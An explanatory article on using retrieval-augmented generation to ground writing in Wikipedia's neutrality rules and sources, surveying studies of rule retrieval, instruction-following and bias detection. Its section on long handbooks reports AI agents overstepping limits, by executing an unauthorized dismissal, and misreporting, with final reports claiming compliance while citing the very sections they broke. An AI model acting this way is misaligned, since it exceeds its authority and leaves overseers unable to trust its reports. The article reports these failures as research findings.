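# Retrieval-augmented generation for writing under a policy: grounding text in guidelines and reliable sources, and its limits

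## Writing under a policy, and what retrieval adds

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search system fetches documents relevant to a request and adds them to a language model's input. The model can then draw on those documents as it writes, and a reader can check the result against them. Basing text on supplied documents in this checkable way is called grounding. Developers adopted RAG mostly to answer factual questions, but it also suits policy-bound writing, which must comply with written rules on content, sourcing and tone. Wikipedia is a well-documented example, with volunteer editors who work under published rules on neutrality and acceptable sources. Someone who wants a language model to draft an article can put both the rules and the sources into its input, in the hope that both will constrain the draft.

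Many other kinds of writing are also done under a policy. British broadcasters must report news with due impartiality under a code that the regulator Ofcom enforces. Drug companies in the European Union write medicine leaflets under headings that the regulator prescribes. Lawyers draft court documents within the limits of statute and precedent. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, a report by Hagen, Mothe and colleagues on a September 2025 research seminar, lists legal document writing among the applications of RAG.

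The running example is a much smaller job, writing a neutral 150-word paragraph on whether the United States should lower its drinking age of 21. Defenders of the current age mostly cite road deaths and public health. Opponents argue that people who can vote and enlist at 18 should be able to buy a beer, and that the law pushes student drinking out of sight. The paragraph has room for six or seven sentences, so the writer has to leave out most of the material in any set of sources.

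### What a language model does with its input

Given a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, a language model computes a probability for every token that could come next. Software picks one, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again, until the text is complete. The probabilities depend on the input (the request, any documents and the text written so far) and on the model's parameters, a very large set of numbers learned in training that don't change while the model writes.

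Training stores grammar, facts, and habits of phrasing and emphasis in those parameters. The learned prior is what a model tends to believe, prefer or write because of its training, before it receives any supplied document. If the request for the drinking-age paragraph comes without documents, the learned prior supplies everything, including the facts, the choice of arguments, their order and the tone. A model without a learned prior could not write a sentence. RAG changes the model's input but not its parameters. At the 2025 seminar, Qingyao Ai of Tsinghua University called this a basic limit of the method, because the model's own knowledge is in its parameters.

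### From documents to draft

Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) named the method in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. They split a December 2018 copy of Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words each. A small neural network called an encoder turned each passage into a vector, a long list of numbers, and a second encoder did the same for each question. The encoders had already been trained so that a question and a passage containing its answer would have a high inner product, which is calculated by multiplying two vectors entry by entry and adding the results. To answer a question, the system retrieved the handful of passages with the highest inner products and joined each one to the question as input for the generator, the language model that writes the answer.

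Many systems add a reranking step between fetching and writing. The encoders process question and passage separately, so the system can compute all the passage vectors in advance. This makes the search fast but rather coarse. A reranker processes the question and one candidate passage together and scores the pair, which would take far too long for 21 million passages but is practical for a few dozen. Lewis and colleagues got their results without a reranker.

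This outline is still in use. Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Factual Yet One-Sided*, used a collection of about 52,000 documents and vectors of 1,024 numbers. Their system ranks the top 50 documents for each question, treats the first 20 as the main candidates and passes five to the model. *Rationale-Augmented Retrieval with Constrained LLM Re-Ranking for Task Discovery* (2025) reviews some newer designs, in which the system decides while writing when to search again, or uses a first response to guide the next search.

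Lewis and colleagues expressed the whole procedure as a probability:

p(y|x) = Σ p(d|x) · p(y|x,d), summed over the retrieved documents d

Here x is the request and y is a text that the system might write. The factor p(d|x) is the weight that the retriever gives to document d for this request, and a higher inner product gives a larger weight. The factor p(y|x,d) is the probability that the generator writes y given both the request and that document. The generator computes this probability one token at a time. The formula is an approximation because the sum covers only the top few documents in the collection.

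Suppose, for example, that the retriever finds two passages for the drinking-age request, a review of traffic research with weight 0.7 and an essay on campus drinking with weight 0.3, and that the generator would write a certain sentence about road deaths with probability 0.5 from the review and 0.1 from the essay. (Real probabilities for whole sentences are far smaller.) The sentence's overall probability is then 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.38. If the two weights are swapped, it drops to 0.22, even though the generator has not changed. The learned prior enters mainly through the second factor in each product, because the generator's parameters determine how it turns a passage into prose.

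Systems like that of Yang and colleagues no longer compute this sum. They put all five documents into a single input, and the model writes from them together. This has a drawback for neutral writing. In 2020, the relative weight of each document was a number that an engineer could inspect. Now the weighting happens inside the model, where the learned prior influences it.

Lewis and colleagues tested how much the documents determine the system's answers by swapping the collection it retrieved from. They listed 82 world leadership posts that had changed hands between December 2016 and December 2018 and asked the system who held each one. With the collection from the matching year, it was right 70% of the time for the 2016 leaders and 68% for the 2018 leaders. With the wrong year's collection, the figures fell to 12% and 4%. The model's parameters were the same throughout, so most of the correct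 answers depended on having the right documents.

The learned prior still influenced the output, though. On Natural Questions, a standard set of factual questions, the system answered 11.8% of questions correctly when no retrieved passage contained the answer. Lewis and colleagues allow that some of those answers may have come from clues in the passages. A task about Ernest Hemingway gave clearer evidence. The passages helped the system start each book title but had little effect on the rest of it. When the researchers gave the generator only the words "The Sun", with no documents, it completed the title *The Sun Also Rises* from memory.

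A paragraph on the drinking age has thousands of acceptable versions and many more unacceptable ones, whereas a book title has only one correct ending. Telling the acceptable versions from the unacceptable ones requires rules as well as sources.

### The Wikipedia rules

The central policy is the neutral point of view (NPOV). In *Recommended Practices for NPOV Research on Wikipedia*, Johnson, Liou and colleagues (2025) explain that the policy is to summarize impartially the significant views that reliable sources have published. They stress that an article should describe a controversy without resolving it or retreating to a middle position. Most of these researchers work for the Wikimedia Foundation, which hosts Wikipedia. In *Seeing Like an AI*, Ashkinaze, Guan and colleagues (2026) list five more detailed principles, which the made-up drinking-age cases below illustrate.

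- Avoid stating opinions as facts. "The law is unfair to young adults" needs an owner, such as a named critic.
- Avoid stating seriously contested assertions as facts. If researchers disagree over whether a lower age would reduce binge drinking, the paragraph has to report the disagreement.
- Avoid stating facts as opinions. "Some believe that the drinking age is 21" casts doubt on something nobody disputes.
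- Prefer nonjudgmental language. "Campaigners claimed" hints at disbelief where "campaigners said" does not.
- Indicate the relative prominence of opposing views. If most of the reliable literature supports one side, giving each side 75 words misleads the reader.

Under the last principle, which Wikipedians call due weight, each view gets space in proportion to its prominence in reliable sources, so views often get unequal space. Johnson and colleagues divide the whole policy into tone and due weight, and regard due weight as just as important as tone and often much harder to assess. An editor can spot a loaded verb by reading the sentence, but has to know the literature to tell whether a view deserves one sentence or three.

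Three further rules cover where content comes from. Wikipedia's verifiability policy requires that readers be able to check any claim against a published reliable source. Quotations, and anything that someone has challenged or is likely to challenge, need a citation next to the text, and the cited source must contain the information explicitly. Editors may still leave out verifiable material that does not improve the article.

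Under the same policy, reliable sources are published, independent and known for checking facts. Peer-reviewed work usually ranks highest in subjects such as medicine and history. Reliability is separate from bias. Johnson and colleagues give the example of a government source that presents only the official view but is still a good authority on the government's position. A campaign group's report could likewise be used in the drinking-age paragraph as evidence of what the group argues.

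Wikipedia's no original research policy forbids conclusions that no source has drawn, including those implied by combining sources. Suppose one passage reports that road deaths fell in some period and another reports that a state raised its drinking age in the same period. Joining the two with "after" suggests that the higher drinking age caused the fall in deaths, which neither passage states. Fluent writers of any kind can easily make this mistake, because smooth prose is full of such connections.

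Neutral point of view (NPOV) policies vary greatly in length. Johnson and colleagues counted 126 language editions of Wikipedia with one. For small editions that have none, *A global standard for Neutral Point of View* (Risker, 2026) presents a proposed common text of a few short paragraphs. English Wikipedia's policy already contains everything in that text and expands on it considerably, and many related guidelines and processes supplement the policy.

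### Policy text and source text

A RAG system can therefore retrieve two kinds of material for the same job. Policy text is the rules, explanations and past decisions that set out how to write. Source text is the documents that supply the facts and viewpoints to report. The two constrain the draft in different ways, even though both end up as tokens in one input.

Source text supplies specific statements for a draft about drinking, and a reader can check each sentence against the page it cites. Policy text says nothing about drinking; it rules out some drafts but allows many others, and checking a draft against it often means judging the whole paragraph. A vector search has a good chance of finding a passage on traffic deaths, because the passage resembles the request in wording and subject. It is less likely to find the NPOV principles, which do not mention alcohol.

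Neither can replace the other, and Yang and colleagues provide evidence for half of this claim. They tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 210 contested questions across 42 topics, with factually sound but one-sided documents added to the collection. They scored each answer +1 if it argued for, 0 if neutral and -1 if it argued against, then averaged the results into a stance score, where a value near zero means no overall lean. The table gives the stance scores at the highest dose of one-sided documents.

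| What the model received | Added documents argue for | Added documents argue against |
|---|---|---|
| Top five documents | +0.373 | -0.325 |
| Top five documents, plus an instruction to weigh both sides | +0.256 | -0.291 |
| Documents reselected for balance, no instruction | +0.153 | +0.038 |
| Documents reselected for balance, plus the instruction | +0.024 | +0.019 |

The instruction helped noticeably in one direction and barely in the other, but changing the documents helped more. Yang and colleagues explain that an instruction cannot add material for a side that is missing. The test is an imperfect guide to Wikipedia because its instruction was a short note rather than a full policy, and its ideal score of zero represents equal treatment, whereas Wikipedia asks for proportionate treatment. Still, a longer set of rules probably could not supply an argument that the search never retrieved,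 unless the model filled the gap from memory, and then the reader would have no document to check.

The no original research policy gives an example of how the same two facts can imply opposite conclusions. One sentence says that the United Nations aims to keep the peace, *but* since its creation there have been 160 wars. Another says that it aims to keep the peace, *and* since its creation there have been *only* 160 wars. The first implies that the UN has failed, and the second that it has succeeded. No source text, however good, settles which wording to use.

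### What remains for the learned prior

Now suppose that the drinking-age job has everything it needs. The model's input holds the five principles, the sourcing rules and five sound passages that cover the main views. Here are two sentences it could write, both invented:

"Traffic researchers credit the age limit with saving lives, although critics say it drives student drinking out of sight."

"Critics say the age limit drives student drinking out of sight, although traffic researchers credit it with saving lives."

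Each version attributes its claims, and each could carry the same citations. But the emphasis falls on whatever comes last, so a paragraph that made the same choice six times in a row would favor one side. The principle on relative prominence is relevant to this choice but doesn't settle it. The model still has to choose the order, the verbs, which of the five passages to open with, and which argument to leave out to stay within 150 words. The phrasing of the request and the order of the passages will have some influence on these choices, and the model's learned prior will determine much of the rest. How much the prior matters when a model has both the rules and the sources is an open question.

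There are early signs that the model itself has some effect. Ashkinaze and colleagues found that different models, judging the same edits under the same instructions, erred in opposite directions, and suggest that the models may have learned different priors about what neutrality is. Yang and colleagues also ran several models on identical retrieved documents. With the collection tilted against, and no correction, Google's Gemma-4-31B scored -0.095 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored -0.424. The gap comes from the models, since nothing else varied. It could mean that they lean differently on the issues, or only that one follows its documents more closely than the other, and the scores alone are not enough to tell which.

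## Getting the right rules in front of the model

English Wikipedia's NPOV policy is about 15,000 words long, according to *Beyond Similarity* (Sun, Xu and Li, 2026). A current language model can take in far more than that, so the simplest way to supply the policy is to paste all of it into the input. This leaves nothing out, and when the policy changes, someone pastes in the new version. *Policy-as-Prompt* (2025), a paper on moderating online posts, lists easy updating as an advantage of this approach but warns that a model's decisions can shift with the prompt's structure and formatting.

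Most of those 15,000 words are irrelevant to any particular sentence, so the main alternative is to supply only the rules that apply. Sun and colleagues compared the two approaches by having a model rewrite 107 sentences that editors had flagged on Wikipedia's neutrality noticeboard, with the goal of removing the problem in each. They first had a language model break the policy into about 120 short rules, each with a condition and an action. They then tried three ways of supplying guidance. In the first, the rewriting model received every rule. In the second, it received the policy passages most similar to the sentence, found by an ordinary vector search. In the third, a model checked each rule separately to see whether the sentence met its condition, and the rewriting model received only the actions of the matching rules. The table shows how often the rewrite fixed the problem.

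| What the rewriting model received | DeepSeek-V4 | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|
| Every rule | 63.5% | 62.6% |
| Most similar passages (best of four search depths) | 60.8% | 58.9% |
| Only the rules judged to apply | 68.2% | 64.5% |

Selecting by applicability did best, but it beat supplying every rule by only five sentences out of 107 for DeepSeek and two for Qwen, and selecting this way takes about 120 extra model calls per sentence. More usefully, the vector search, the standard method in RAG, did worse than no selection. A language model graded the rewrites, and two people who checked 40 of the cases ranked the three methods in the same order. Sun and colleagues kept only cases where the problem lay within a single sentence, so the test has little to do with due weight.

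### Why a search for rules misses them

Vector search can miss the rule that a biased sentence breaks, because the sentence shares its subject with the source text, while the rule is about opinions, attribution and voice. In an example from Sun and colleagues, a sentence calls Hamas a "militant organization", and the search returned a passage on how to describe political movements. The rule that applied, on stating disputed characterizations in Wikipedia's own voice, ranked low because it had little in common with the sentence.

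The same thing would happen with a draft on the drinking age. In the invented sentence "The outdated limit forces students to drink in secret," the word "outdated" is an opinion attributed to no one, and "forces" treats a disputed effect as settled. Neither fault has to do with alcohol, but a vector search would probably favor passages about young people, law or health. A keyword search would look through the policy for "limit", "students" and "drink", and any hits would be accidental.

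Fetching more passages can help one model and hurt another. DeepSeek's success rate rose from 55.1% with five passages to 60.8% with twenty, while Qwen's fell from 57.0% to 53.3%. *Beyond Retrieval Relevance* (2026) found a trade-off with rules for automated driving. When one system fetched 16 rules instead of five, it found 66% of the relevant risk rules rather than 18%, but the share of fetched rules that applied to the scene fell from 11% to 8%. In *Beyond Factual Knowledge* (2026), with a collection of 1,000 rules, keyword search, vector search and a combination of the two all suffered from a mismatch in meaning.

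Dividing the policy into neater rules helps little on its own. When Sun and colleagues ran the vector search over their rules instead of raw passages, Qwen's success rate rose only from 53.3% to 54.2%. Checking whether the retrieved text applied raised it to 59.8% with the raw passages and 64.5% with the rules.

Another option is to change the query. *Factorized Hypothesis Search for Evidence-to-Taxonomy Retrieval* (2026) describes a system that matches facts to entries in a fixed list of concepts. When the researchers replaced each query with the correct concept's own label and definition, the search put that concept in its top ten every time. By analogy, a search for "opinion stated as fact without attribution" should find the right neutrality rule. But a person or model has to diagnose the sentence before writing that query, which is most of the work.

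The wording of the rules also matters. Sun and colleagues contrast the condition "The text is biased", which gives a model almost nothing to check, with one that asks whether a sentence makes an evaluative statement in the author's voice without attribution. The matching action is to use a neutral term or name the source of the judgment, rather than to "make the text neutral". When the researchers skipped the step that made rules concrete in this way, DeepSeek's success rate fell from 68.2% to 63.6%, the largest drop from omitting any step in preparing the rules.

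### Summaries, explanations and examples

A summary uses few tokens and gives the model fewer rules to apply at once. The proposed global NPOV text, which is a few paragraphs long, could serve as the summary for neutrality. But a summary may keep the principles and drop the exceptions and borderline cases, where a writer most needs help.

In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) tested models on 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky. They divided the guidance into 242 words of category definitions, 1,574 words on the reasons behind the policy and 1,198 words of detailed rules and exceptions. With the definitions alone, the models flagged many more posts than human annotators did. Adding the detailed rules and exceptions roughly halved the flagging rate and raised F1 by up to 25%. (F1 combines the share of flagged posts that broke the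 rules with the share of rule-breaking posts that the model caught.) Adding the reasons also helped, but less consistently. Reasons might matter more in cases that the rules did not foresee, but the study did not test those cases separately.

Worked examples can show a model where a boundary lies when a definition can't. Majumdar and colleagues found that Google's Gemini 3.5 did about as well with examples as with the full written policy (F1 of 0.59 and 0.60), while the smaller Gemma 4 did somewhat worse with examples than with the policy (0.47 and 0.52). Only 27 of the 1,000 posts in their random sample broke the rules, so small gaps mean little. The examples made Gemma more than six times slower, mostly because many contained images, but examples of encyclopedia prose would not have this problem. *Open-Domain Safety Policy Construction* (2026) found that a structured policy document worked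 better than either bare definitions or a handful of examples for two small models.

Typical cases of each violation worked best as examples. The past cases most similar to the post under review did much worse, because the models began to flag too much. This was probably because nearly all the examples were violations, with only ten safe posts among them, so a harmless post appeared next to dozens of violations that resembled it. For neutrality, this is a reason to show the model acceptable sentences alongside biased ones.

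### Past decisions

Wikipedia has a large stock of past decisions. *I Beg to Differ* (2021) describes how editors argue over wording on an article's talk page, tag the disputed sections or phrases, and explain their changes in edit summaries. If they can't agree, they can ask a volunteer to mediate. An old argument about the drinking-age article could show how editors applied the general rules to this subject. Such an argument is much easier to find than a rule because it uses the same vocabulary as the new draft.

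*CaseLaw* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a moderation system for the Chinese platform Xiaohongshu that decides entirely from precedents. A model first condenses each post into a structured description of its main claim, topic and type of expression, with quoted evidence. The system then finds the 16 most similar cases in a library of 40,000. Each case that is similar enough counts as a vote for its own label, and if no case is similar enough, a person decides. When the policy changes, staff relabel the stored cases and don't change the model. The researchers tested the system on 50,000 posts, 10,000 of which had a different correct label after a policy change. At best, 86.8% of the posts the system assigned to a category belonged there, and it caught 90.1% of the posts that belonged to a category.

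That is good evidence that precedents help sort posts, but writing a paragraph is a very different task from voting on a label. A talk page contains arguments rather than labels, and some threads end without agreement. Someone would have to extract what the editors decided and why before a model could use a thread as a precedent.

### What happens as rules multiply

All these additions make the input longer and give the model more to follow. In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) measured the effect on compliance by asking five models to write a short essay that followed 10 to 160 rules at once. Every prompt included the same five rules: a word-count range, a required first word, a required closing sentence, a fixed number of paragraphs and a ban on exclamation marks. The rest required or banned particular words. Software checked every rule, and an essay counted as fully compliant only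 if it broke none.

| Model | 10 rules | 20 | 40 | 80 | 120 | 160 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.8% | 75.0% | 23.8% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini Flash | 91.9% | 82.5% | 31.2% | 1.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku | 85.0% | 59.4% | 11.9% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen 35B | 72.5% | 45.0% | 10.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen 27B | 58.8% | 35.0% | 9.4% | 0.6% | 0% | 0% |

Every extra rule is another chance to fail, but the success rate falls faster than that alone would explain. Sonnet 5 satisfied all ten rules 93.8% of the time. If each further ten had the same chance, it would satisfy all forty about 77% of the time (0.938 to the fourth power), but the measured rate was 23.8%. The rules evidently interfere with each other. Part of this may come from the artificial task, since dozens of compulsory words are hard to fit into a short essay. An essay that fails may still follow nearly all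 of its rules.

Eliav also tested four formats for the rules: formatted lists, plain text, continuous prose and tables. No format was consistently best, and performance reached the floor by 80 rules in all of them. The share of individual rules followed usually differed by only a couple of percentage points between formatted lists and plain text. The one large exception was Gemini Flash at 40 rules, where the share was 18 percentage points lower in prose than in plain text. Eliav advises redesigning the job at about 40 rules, for example by splitting the rules across several steps. That sounds sensible, but Eliav did not test whether splitting helps.

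Purpura, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Deconstructing Instruction-Following*, tested shorter lists of up to 20 rules, most of them the kind real writers follow. Compliance dropped for nearly all models above 15 rules. Some models followed rules early in the list more reliably, while others did better with late ones. The rule closest to NPOV, to avoid unsourced superlatives, was among the hardest. The models followed it only 66% to 79% of the time, although they almost always kept to a requested tone.

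### Long handbooks

Real policies also have exceptions, and their sections depend on each other. *HANDBOOK.md* (Panavas, Minus and colleagues, 2026) tests AI agents (models that can use tools) on 65 office tasks built around company handbooks of 20 to 124 pages. In each task, the agent received files, a mailbox and other office software, along with a short request, such as to deal with the day's unread emails. The handbook determined the correct response. Each task had its own version of the handbook, with different thresholds or different people in charge, so a model could not rely on a policy it remembered. Software checked 824 criteria across the tasks, 28% of which covered things the agent must not do.

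An attempt passed only if it met every criterion. As of July 2026, the best of 30 model configurations, Claude Fable 5 at its highest reasoning setting, passed 36.2% of attempts. The best configuration from any other company, GPT-5.6 Sol, passed 23.5%, and the weakest of the 30 passed 0.8%. Many failures were near misses. Allowing one missed criterion raised Claude Opus 4.8's pass rate from 21.9% to about 46%. The tasks took around 30 tool calls on average, so the low scores can't be attributed to document length alone.

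Panavas and colleagues found four common patterns in the failures:

- A request displaced the policy. One handbook let only two named people authorize a dismissal. When a vice president who was neither of them ordered one by email, GPT-5.5 carried it out in every attempt the researchers examined.
- The agent ran a check and then ignored the result. Claude Opus 4.8 looked into a suspicious $7,500 approval, mistook the junior analyst who had posted it for the finance controller, and cleared the item.
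- The agent skipped the check. Gemini 3.5 Flash submitted a medical request without opening the lab report, which was one day out of date.
- The final report claimed compliance anyway, often citing the very sections that the agent had broken.

The last pattern matters for anyone considering asking a model whether its draft meets the NPOV policy. More generally, the agents could usually find and quote the handbook, but having the right text in the input did not ensure that they followed it.

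Eliav and Panavas et al. both tested rules that software can check, such as a set number of paragraphs or a ban on sending email. Software can't settle whether a paragraph gives road safety its due weight, and two careful editors may disagree about it. The figures from these studies therefore poorly predict how well a model will follow neutrality rules, though they do suggest keeping the list of rules short.

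### Turning unwritten practice into rules

Some of what editors know is not written in any policy, so no search can retrieve it. An experienced editor may see at once that a sentence is wrong for an encyclopedia without being able to state the rule. In *Editorial Alignment*, Enni, Bilstrup and colleagues (2026) tried to write this knowledge down at a Nordic online encyclopedia that was developing a chatbot to answer questions from its articles.

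At the first workshop, in late 2025, four senior editors, a project manager and a researcher met to criticize a prototype and propose improvements. The editors worried that the chatbot would repeat outdated articles and that its formal tone would put off young readers. They clearly had a different tone in mind, but they did not define it precisely enough to build into the system.

In the second workshop, in spring 2026, four senior editors worked on actual text. Beforehand, each editor received 20 real questions with the chatbot's answers and edited three of the answers. The group discussed the edits, drew up a list of values and rules, and resolved the contradictions. The editors then edited four new answers that the researchers had produced with Claude Sonnet 4.6 in deliberately unsuitable styles, including those of a storyteller and a social media personality who used emojis. This time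 they had to justify every change from the list, or amend the list if they couldn't. Finally, they ranked the entries by value and implementation effort.

The editors objected mostly to the content and structure of the real answers. An overview of a dialect didn't explain its central terms. An answer about a form of neurodivergence was accurate but left out context, and the editors thought it could reinforce a prejudice. Someone who asked about train departures got the history and geography of the stations before learning that the chatbot couldn't help. When the editors reviewed the invented answers, they raised objections to style that hadn't come up in the first workshop or the earlier discussion. They rejected chattiness, condescension, figurative language and any attempt to guess what the reader knew or felt.

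The result was five values: respect the reader's time and attention, give suitable context, present material so that people can learn from it, don't talk down to them, and keep the tone neutral and measured. The group turned these into twelve rules, paraphrased here:

- **Structure:** open with a lead paragraph that sums up the answer; show how the system understood the question; keep fine detail for the text after the lead.
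- **Explanation:** define the essential concepts; cut jargon and academic phrasing; give the time and place of historical facts; take examples only from the source articles.
- **Tone:** make no value judgments or emotional appeals; don't address the reader; don't make assumptions about the reader; avoid figurative and narrative language.
- **House style:** follow the encyclopedia's existing guide on matters such as abbreviations.

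Several of these are concrete enough to check, and the developers soon rebuilt the answer format around a lead paragraph. The value about context covers the neurodivergence case, but none of the twelve rules would help a model recognize that an accurate answer is misleading because of what it omits. Recognizing such omissions is also the hardest part of NPOV. Enni and colleagues do not report how often the revised chatbot followed the rules. They point out that management owns the project and can override the editors' standard.

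### Rules for the drinking-age paragraph

The paragraph needs only a few rules from Wikipedia's policies. In this set, they are rewritten as conditions and actions, following Sun and colleagues.

| If the draft... | then... |
|---|---|
| judges the law or either side in its own voice | name who holds that opinion, or cut it |
| states an effect of the law that reliable sources dispute | report the disagreement |
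| hedges a fact that nobody disputes | state it plainly |
| uses a verb that hints at doubt or approval, such as "claimed" | use "said" or similar |
| links facts from different sources | keep the link only if a source makes it |
| contains a quotation or a claim someone may challenge | cite a source that explicitly supports it |
| covers more than one view | give each view space according to its prominence in reliable sources |

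The 150-word limit and the single-paragraph requirement bring the total to nine rules, fewer than in Eliav's easiest test. An editor could add two or three pairs of biased and acceptable sentences, and a summary of any relevant talk-page decision.

A search based on the request would be unlikely to find everything on this list. The word "neutral" appears throughout a neutrality policy, so searching for it hardly narrows the results, while "drinking" and "age" match the source text. The rule on linking facts is especially easy to miss because it is in a different policy, the one on original research. A vector search on a sentence that links falling road deaths to a higher drinking age would probably return traffic studies instead of that rule.

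Matching rules by applicability is difficult before there is a draft. Sun and colleagues started from finished sentences, but a request alone doesn't show whether the model will write "claimed". With so few rules, it is simplest to supply them all at the start and check each sentence against them afterwards. The rule on prominence needs a separate check of the whole paragraph, because no single sentence can break it.

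## How well models apply a neutrality policy they have been given

Checking a draft sentence by sentence only works if the model can tell when a sentence breaks a rule. Ashkinaze and colleagues tested whether models can do this for neutral language, whether they can repair a sentence that an editor has already found biased, and whether ordinary readers like the repair. Their study first appeared in 2024 and was published in final form in May 2026, so its models are old, but newer tests cover only part of what it tested.

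The sentences came from the Wikipedia Neutrality Corpus, which Pryzant and colleagues built in 2020 from revisions dating from 2004 to 2019. The corpus keeps revisions whose edit summary gave neutrality as the reason, and pairs each biased sentence with the editor's rewrite. It covers three kinds of biased language:

- Framing bias is loaded wording, such as "best" or "pilfered from".
- Epistemological bias makes a claim sound more or less believable than it should.
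- Demographic bias presupposes something about a group, for instance that all programmers are men.

In principle, a reader can spot all three without looking anything up. This makes the corpus convenient for testing models, but it also means the tests don't cover due weight.

### Telling biased sentences from neutral ones

Ashkinaze and colleagues took 300 sentences, half of them biased originals and half editors' rewrites, and asked GPT-4, ChatGPT 3.5 and Mistral-Medium to label each one biased or neutral. They tried three prompts. The minimal prompt contained no policy, only an instruction to act as an expert encyclopedia editor. The second listed Wikipedia's five NPOV principles word for word, and the third listed four narrower rules on language that matched the kinds of bias in the corpus. They ran each prompt once without examples and once with ten labeled examples on the same topic.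 The table shows how often the models agreed with the editors, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

| Prompt | GPT-4 | Mistral-Medium | ChatGPT 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 59% | 57% | 57% |
| Minimal, with examples | 61% | 61% | 56% |
| Five NPOV principles | 63% | 60% | 53% |
| Five NPOV principles, with examples | 59% | 57% | 55% |
| Four language rules | 61% | 59% | 53% |
| Four language rules, with examples | 60% | 58% | 57% |

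Each figure has a standard error of about three percentage points, and the choice of prompt made no statistically significant difference for any of the models. Supplying Wikipedia's principles was no better than supplying nothing. Of the more elaborate methods tried with GPT-4, the best combined step-by-step reasoning with 20 worked examples and reached 64%, but that run left only about 90 sentences for testing, so the extra point is not meaningful. When GPT-4 wrote and refined its own prompt, it scored 61%.

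One possible explanation is that the models had already learned the principles in training. Johnson and colleagues point out that nearly all commercial language models were trained on Wikipedia. The prompt also contained only five one-line principles, without the explanations and exceptions in the full policy, so the result is weak evidence of what effect the full text might have.

Most sentences were either easy or hard for the models. The easy biased ones usually contained giveaway words, such as "brilliant" and "excellent" in a description of a novel. The bias in the hard ones was less obvious. For example, one stated that a bill "protects americans against discrimination based on their genetic information", and the editor may have objected that "protects" assumes the law works.

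Relying on giveaway words also produced false alarms. One sentence reported that an advertisement had called Barack Obama a "hypocrite" for not supporting armed guards in schools. GPT-4 labeled it biased and explained that "hypocrite" was an opinion stated as a fact. But the sentence attributes the word to the advertisement, as the policy asks writers to do with opinions. GPT-4 could evidently state the rule and find the one word it might cover, but it missed the attribution. Mistral-Medium made the same mistake with a sentence reporting that Iran's rulers had denounced the necktie as a decadent symbol.

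This habit would cause problems in the drinking-age paragraph, which mostly reports other people's opinions. A model could flag "Opponents call the law hypocritical" even though that sentence follows the policy.

### Where each model draws the line

The three models had similar accuracy but made different mistakes. Without examples, ChatGPT 3.5 called 83% of the sentences biased, although only half were. Mistral-Medium instead missed many of the biased sentences, while GPT-4 made both kinds of error about equally often. All three models received the same sentences and prompts, so the difference came from the models. Giving ChatGPT 3.5 ten examples lowered the share it called biased to 59% but did not make it noticeably more accurate.

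A model's accuracy at detecting bias depends on both how well it ranks sentences from less to more biased and its threshold, the point in that ranking where it starts to label them "biased". With a lower threshold, the model misses less bias but raises more false alarms, so it can shift the balance between these errors without getting better at recognizing bias.

A newer study shows how much a prompt can change the threshold for flagging a sentence. *Evaluating LLM-Based Bias Detection on Wikipedia* (Ahamed, Wang and Matthews, 2026) tested three of Anthropic's Claude models on 400 sentences from the same corpus. The simplest of the four prompts asked only for a label. The others added a summary of the policy, then a fuller explanation, then examples. The table below gives the share of sentences flagged, calculated from the reported precision and recall. The correct share was 50%.

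| Model | Accuracy, bare request | Accuracy, explained policy | Flagged, bare request | Flagged, explained policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 58.0% | 56.5% | 53% | 82% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 63.0% | 65.5% | 30% | 53% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 51.75% | 69.0% | 6% | 49% |

Sonnet 4.5's rise from near chance to 69.0% is weaker evidence that a policy helps than it appears, because with the bare request the model called 378 of the 400 sentences neutral. All three models flagged many more sentences once they had the policy. Claude 3 Haiku caught about 56 more biased sentences but wrongly flagged about 62 more neutral ones, so its accuracy did not improve. Adding examples to the explanation made no significant difference for Sonnet 4.5, which scored 67.0% with them.

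The longer prompts also all told the model to count even slight violations as biased, which the bare prompt did not. Ashkinaze and colleagues included a similar instruction in all their main prompts, even the minimal one, and in their study the policy made no difference. This instruction, rather than the explanation of neutrality, may therefore account for much of Sonnet 4.5's improvement, but nobody has tested its effect separately.

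A lower threshold for flagging probably doesn't explain all of the change. Under the bare request, Sonnet 4.5 flagged 22 sentences, and the editors judged 15 of them (68%) biased. With the explained policy it flagged 197, of which they judged 137 (70%) biased. If only the threshold had dropped, the share of correct flags should have fallen, because a cautious model flags its surest cases first. The share held steady, which suggests that Sonnet 4.5 also got better at telling biased sentences from neutral ones, though 22 sentences is a small sample.

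The 69% and GPT-4's 63% come from test sets that aren't comparable, so the difference doesn't show that models have improved, though they may well have. In the older study, the neutral sentences were editors' rewrites of biased ones, and the two versions often differed by only a word or two. Ahamed and colleagues took their neutral sentences from a separate neutral part of the corpus. These sentences can also differ from the biased ones in subject, length and style, which probably makes the task easier. The prompts differed too. Sonnet 4.5 dates from September 2025, and a current model might do better on either set.

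Ahamed and colleagues also report that Sonnet 4.5 disagreed with the editors on 64.3% of medical sentences, against 31.0% overall. That figure is weak evidence about how the model would handle writing on alcohol and health, because it comes from nine disagreements in only 14 sentences, and its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 39% to 84%. Medicine also had the highest rate of nine categories, and the highest rate among several small groups is often high by chance. The researchers acknowledge that the small groups are unreliable. They also sorted sentences by keyword, so the word "treatment" was enough for a sentence to count as medical. Their list of rates contains at least one error, since no whole number of sentences out of nine gives the 31.4% shown for legal writing.

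Newer models still differ widely in how much slant they accept as neutral. Vlahos, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia*, had four models rate articles on 1,394 politicians from Wikipedia and from Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by xAI's model Grok. All four received the same definition of neutrality, based on NPOV. DeepSeek-V4-Pro called 86.9% of the articles neutral, Mistral-Medium-3.5 about 83%, Grok-4 about 68% and Claude Opus 4.6 only 25%. The models seldom disagreed about which way an article leaned, so they differed mostly in how much slant they tolerated. When Vlahos and colleagues removed the definition for a sample of 100 article pairs, 86% of the ratings stayed exactly the same. This fits the older finding that a definition of neutrality does little to change a model's own standard. No people rated the articles, so the study can't show which model's standard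 is closest to that of Wikipedia's editors.

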